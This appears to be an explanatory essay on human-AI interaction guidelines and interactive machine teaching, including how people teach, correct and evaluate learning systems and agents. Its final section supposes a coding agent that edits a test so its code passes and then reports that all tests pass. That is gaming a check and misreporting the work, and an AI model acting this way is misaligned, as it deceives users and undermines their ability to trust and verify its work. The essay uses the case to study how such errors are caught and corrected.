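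Capturing intent is hard because the same action can mean different things. ReGroup, a tool for making groups of friends on a social network, treated skipped contacts as people who didn't belong in the group. That is often right, but the user might have overlooked a name or still be deciding. To follow the principle of capturing intent, the designer has to choose a teacher model, which is a set of assumptions about what the user's actions mean, and the principle gives little help in choosing one.

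### How Microsoft checked its 18 guidelines

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) presents 18 guidelines, eight of which correspond to principles from Horvitz. The team grouped 168 recommendations from products, articles and research into 35 concepts and kept 20. They reduced these to 18 after 11 team members tried them on 13 products.

Several guidelines apply directly to teaching: make corrections easy, encourage specific feedback, show how an action will affect later behaviour, adapt cautiously, and tell people when the system changes. The team dropped advice that evaluators couldn't see in an interface, including Horvitz's rule about weighing costs and benefits and a suggestion to be especially conservative at the beginning. Both concern the underlying model and may matter a great deal for a system that learns.

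Next, 49 design practitioners looked for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products, such as email programs and music recommenders. They gave 785 usable responses: 313 applications of a guideline, 277 violations, 89 neutral cases and 106 judgements that a guideline didn't apply. They found examples of most guidelines in most product categories, but reported none of cautious adaptation in activity trackers or of doing less when unsure in social networks. Explanations were among the features most often missing. The team then reworded nine guidelines, and a majority of 11 other experts preferred the new wording for eight of the nine.

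These guidelines have been checked more than most design rules, but only for relevance and clarity. Nobody measured whether people did better with products that followed them. The practitioners were also told to look for examples, and earned more if they supplied screenshots, so it isn't surprising that they found so many. The 277 violations are cases where designers thought something was missing, which doesn't show that its absence harmed users.

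The guidelines can also conflict. Amershi and colleagues point out that a complex model that keeps learning from its user may be unable to show what each action will do. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page offers a workbook for deciding which guidelines to prioritise.

### Machine teaching as a discipline

In learning theory, machine teaching means calculating the best lesson for a known learner. Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft gave the term a broader meaning in *Machine Teaching* (2017). They argued that machine-learning research aims to improve the learner, and that a separate discipline should work on making the teacher more productive.

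Simard and colleagues compared machine teaching to programming. Programmers can divide a problem into parts, keep old versions, find faults, and hand their work to someone else, usually without knowing how the compiler works. Simard and colleagues wanted teachers to be able to do the same, and to change the learning algorithm without starting the teaching over. In *Interactive Machine Teaching* (2020), Gonzalo Ramos and colleagues described teaching as a loop of planning what to teach, explaining it to the learner, and reviewing the result. They built a teaching environment and observed people without machine-learning expertise using it.

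Pinhanez added four requirements for systems taught by experts in other subjects. The system should be transparent, explain itself, accept several kinds of teaching, and retrain quickly, since people dislike waiting more than about five seconds. He also imagined a group of nutritionists teaching one assistant for people with diabetes. If two of them contradicted each other, the assistant would return the question to the group to discuss.

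The case for this discipline rests mostly on argument and observation. It is persuasive about tools that programmers already rely on, such as version histories, but less persuasive about separating what is taught from the algorithm that learns it, because the same examples can be excellent for one algorithm and redundant for another.

### Revisions for agents

The 2019 guidelines came from products that mostly did one small thing at a time. *Designing The Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that older design frameworks assumed predictable software, and that recovering from an agent's mistake may require a conversation about what went wrong and what the goal should be. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) catalogued interface patterns in 22 agent systems, which shows designers what others have built but not whether it works.

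*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct successor to the earlier sets of design rules. The team searched one library for papers published since 2019 with "human-agent", or both "agent" and "design", in the title, and derived 14 principles from the 106 that remained after screening. New concerns include negotiating who is in control as the work proceeds, remembering people's goals, and avoiding unhealthy dependence.

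One rule, based on experiments with a collaborative game, is to put predictable errors ahead of accuracy. Suppose one agent makes ten mistakes in 100 invoices, all in the 12 with foreign dates, while another makes five that could be anywhere. Someone who knows the first agent's pattern can catch all its mistakes by checking those 12 invoices, but would have to check all 100 to catch the second agent's. The rule fails if nobody has noticed the pattern.

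Three of the researchers rated nine agents against the principles, from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). Claude Code averaged +0.43. Across all nine, the agents scored lowest on preventing dependence (−1.22) and also scored below zero on remembering goals (−0.50). The ratings are the researchers' own judgements after about an hour and a half per agent, which is a short time for judging how an agent behaves over months.

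Many of the 106 papers studied scripted agents that predate language models. Zhu and colleagues reply that their principles concern the relationship between person and agent, whatever technology the agent uses. That is plausible for predictable errors but less convincing for the timing of interruptions, because an agent that works alone for an hour interrupts people for different reasons than a voice assistant does.

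### Eight rules and their evidence

The table combines these sets with the experiments on teachers. The last two rules rest on expert judgement alone.

| Rule | Fault it answers | Evidence | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask when the answer could change the next step, and let people postpone it | People tire of questions and approve by habit | Experiment with Simon's 24 teachers, and the utility argument from Horvitz | A learner that is confidently wrong doesn't ask |
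| Show the best and worst matches, with a separate random sample for accuracy | A screen of good results hides errors | User experiment with CueFlik for the matches, statistical reasoning for the sample | A small sample misses rare, serious faults |
| Provide undo and a history of models | One slip can spoil a lesson | User studies of several teaching tools | It can't recall an email that has gone out |
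| Explain results where people can also correct the cause | People fix symptoms one at a time | Controlled experiments, with mixed results | A correction can fix one case and spoil others |
| Let people group doubtful items and decide later | Their idea of the category changes | User studies of structured labelling | It takes longer on large, simple jobs |
| Give teachers a strategy in plain words | They choose uninformative examples | Experiment with ten people per group | The strategy may suit only one kind of learner |
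| State the task's goal and limits first | People give inconsistent input | Expert judgement alone | People may pursue a stated score for its own sake |
| Tell people when the system has changed | They teach from an outdated mental model | Expert judgement alone | People stop reading frequent notices |

An untested rule can still be worth following. Telling people about changes takes little effort and would be worth doing even if the benefit were small. Experiments matter more for a rule such as providing explanations, because explanations take people's time and can lead them to make the model worse.

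### Is teaching worth the effort?

People may ignore a well-designed teaching tool because they have other things to do. Alan Blackwell's attention investment model (2002) treats this as a decision about how to use their attention. He developed it to explain when people bother to program a computer instead of doing a task by hand. In the model, they compare the attention that programming would take with the attention it might save later, allowing for the risk that it saves nothing or creates more work.

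Suppose a support worker spends time each week moving messages that a classifier has misfiled. She could spend 60 minutes teaching it. She thinks there is a 60% chance that this will save her five minutes a week for the next 20 weeks, or 100 minutes in all. She also sees a 10% chance that she will make the classifier worse and need 120 minutes to repair it. Her expected gain is

0.6 × 100 − 60 − 0.1 × 120 = −12 minutes

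so she is right to go on moving messages by hand.

An undo button that makes the repair almost instant raises the expected gain to zero. Now suppose the classifier also updates as she teaches, and she can tell after ten minutes whether it is improving. She will spend the other 50 minutes only if it is, so the lesson takes 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 40 minutes on average. Her expected gain is 60 − 40 = 20 minutes. Teaching the classifier is now worthwhile, even though the learning algorithm is no more accurate than before.

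Few people would do these calculations, and their guesses can be badly off. Someone who thinks teaching has a 30% chance of working may never open the tool. Dudley and Kristensson also describe the opposite problem, in which some users of an early program for building decision trees worked hard to raise its accuracy for little real gain. Attention investment can explain this effort if the users overestimated the benefit. But the model can explain any behaviour if researchers infer people's estimates from what they do, so a fair test would require asking people for their estimates beforehand.

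### Change the algorithm, the interface or the teacher?

When people's teaching doesn't suit a learner, a developer can change how the learner interprets the teaching, change what the interface lets people express, or train people to teach differently. A developer could have used any of these fixes for the virtual dogs and maze robots that went in circles to collect praise.

| What to change | Example | What it costs |
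|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Let the task continue after the goal, and have the learner plan ahead | Engineering time, more computation in large tasks, and a new assumption about teachers that may be wrong |
| Interface | Add an encouragement button that the learner doesn't count as reward | Design work, and some attention from every user, who must notice the button and use it as intended |
| Teacher | Tell people to reward only reaching the goal | A lesson for each new teacher, and slow early learning because useful feedback is rare |

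Engineers can change an algorithm once for everyone, but each teacher has to be trained separately. If changing the algorithm takes 200 hours, the same time would give 800 people a 15-minute lesson. A company with ten full-time raters should probably train them, but the maker of a household robot with a million owners shouldn't expect to train those owners, especially since each may teach the robot only a few things and has little reason to sit through a lesson.

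Training people to avoid a "mistake" is also risky when the mistake carries information. Teaching Sophie's players to stop using rewards as hints would have made the reward signal cleaner but lost the hints, while adding a separate button for hints kept both. In the delivery game, training people to judge by partial return made the learned reward worse, so it makes sense to check that an algorithm would work with the teaching it asks for before training people to provide it.

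An interface change can fail in ways that are harder to detect. If half the users never notice the encouragement button, the learner still receives their praise as reward, and the developer may think the problem is solved. The three repairs can be combined, but testing them only together won't show which one helped.

### Testing with simulated teachers

Researchers often test these systems with a simulated teacher, which costs almost nothing and can repeat a lesson thousands of times. The simulated teacher is usually an oracle, which takes its answers from the correct labels or the true reward. Testing with an oracle makes algorithms look better than they would with people, and it inflates the results of some algorithms more than others.

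A learning system can have people compare the two options whose ranking is least certain. If the ranking is uncertain because the options are almost equally good, people will also find them hard to compare. With a score gap of 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a person will choose the better option only 55% of the time. A majority vote would need roughly 270 independent answers to be right 95% of the time, while an oracle, which is always right, would need to answer only once. Asking about the closest pairs can therefore look effective in simulations that use an oracle but waste a real teacher's time.

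Kimin Lee and colleagues built B-Pref (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from comparisons between short clips of behaviour, to test how learners handle teachers with more realistic faults. Its simulated teachers can give wrong answers at random, become less reliable when two clips are close in quality, call such clips equal, or skip a pair in which neither clip is good. They can also give too much weight to the end of a clip. Suppose clip A earns 3, 0 and 0 points over three steps, while clip B earns 0, 0 and 2. A is better, with 3 points to 2. But if the teacher counts the last step in full, the middle step at half and the first at a quarter, A scores 0.75 and B scores 2, so the teacher prefers B.

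Lee and colleagues found that leading methods of the time often did poorly when simulated teachers gave wrong answers. Simulating each fault separately shows a developer which one causes trouble and therefore which repair to try. But simulated teachers have only the faults researchers think to give them, in amounts the researchers choose. They don't get bored, revise their goals or change their approach after watching the learner.

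### Testing with people

Tests with real users capture human faults, but the results are hard to generalise. Dudley and Kristensson point out that people can't unlearn a problem once they have seen it. Someone who has taught one version of a system is no longer new to teaching it when they try the next. Varying the order of the versions between people helps to average out the effect of practice, though what they learned from one version may still affect how they use the other.

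Recruiting new people for each version avoids this but requires large groups. A study needs about 80 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 80% in the share of people who succeed. Many experiments on how people teach have been much smaller.

People may also be teaching something that only they can judge, such as which songs suit their mood. Dudley and Kristensson suggest that researchers agree on shared datasets and tasks. This would make interfaces easier to compare, but participants would be teaching a concept that someone else had defined, and researchers could miss what happens when participants change their minds. Researchers could keep both kinds of evidence by giving everyone a shared task and a personal one. For the personal task, participants could label the same test items before and after teaching. Differences between the two sets of labels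 would suggest how much their goal had changed, or how inconsistently they label.

Even a well-run study concerns a particular model. If a developer replaces that model, the new one may respond differently to the same teaching, and people may adapt in different ways. The earlier result is still a reason to try a design, but the developer has to test it again with the new model.

### Correcting a coding agent

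Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to speed up a program that exports invoices. She says at the start that the file format must not change, because customers' software reads the files. The agent has no other way of knowing this, and a faster program that broke their software would be useless to her.

Suppose an agent finds an old function that seems unnecessary and estimates a 70% chance that the user would want it deleted. If she would need 30 minutes to rebuild it after a mistaken deletion, the expected loss is 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes. Answering a question takes her two minutes, so the agent should ask. If the agent has saved a version that she can restore in one minute, the expected loss is only 0.3 minutes, so it should delete the function and list the deletion in its summary. Good undo therefore reduces the number of questions worth asking, as long as the user would notice a wrong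 deletion in time.

The agent reports that all the tests pass. She checks the changed files and finds that it edited a date format test so that its new code would pass. She tells it to restore the test and fix the code.

When a user corrects an agent's work on a test, the agent can't tell from the correction alone how widely it applies. She could mean that test, every test in the project, or all her future work. When Amershi and colleagues tried out their guidelines, their evaluators confused correcting one case with changing a general setting. The interface could show the three options beside the user's correction, with "this time only" as the default.

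A standing instruction might take her five minutes to write. If she expects to lose ten minutes to the same mistake twice more, and the instruction is likely to work, it is worth writing. "Never edit tests" would be quick to write, but it would stop the agent from updating the tests when the format has to change. She could instead write that these tests protect a format customers rely on, and that the agent should ask before editing them. This follows Zhu and colleagues' advice to store people's goals and values as well as their past actions. Before saving the instruction, the interface could list earlier changes that the instruction would have affected. If the list included several edits she had been happy with, she could narrow the instruction.

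She still has to check the export program. Since the agent had altered one of the tests, its report that they all passed was poor evidence that the program worked. She can run the old and new programs on the same random sample of invoices, plus a few unusual ones the sample might miss, and compare the files. She should also keep the date case as a test of the agent itself and rerun it when the agent's maker releases a new model, which may interpret her instruction differently.
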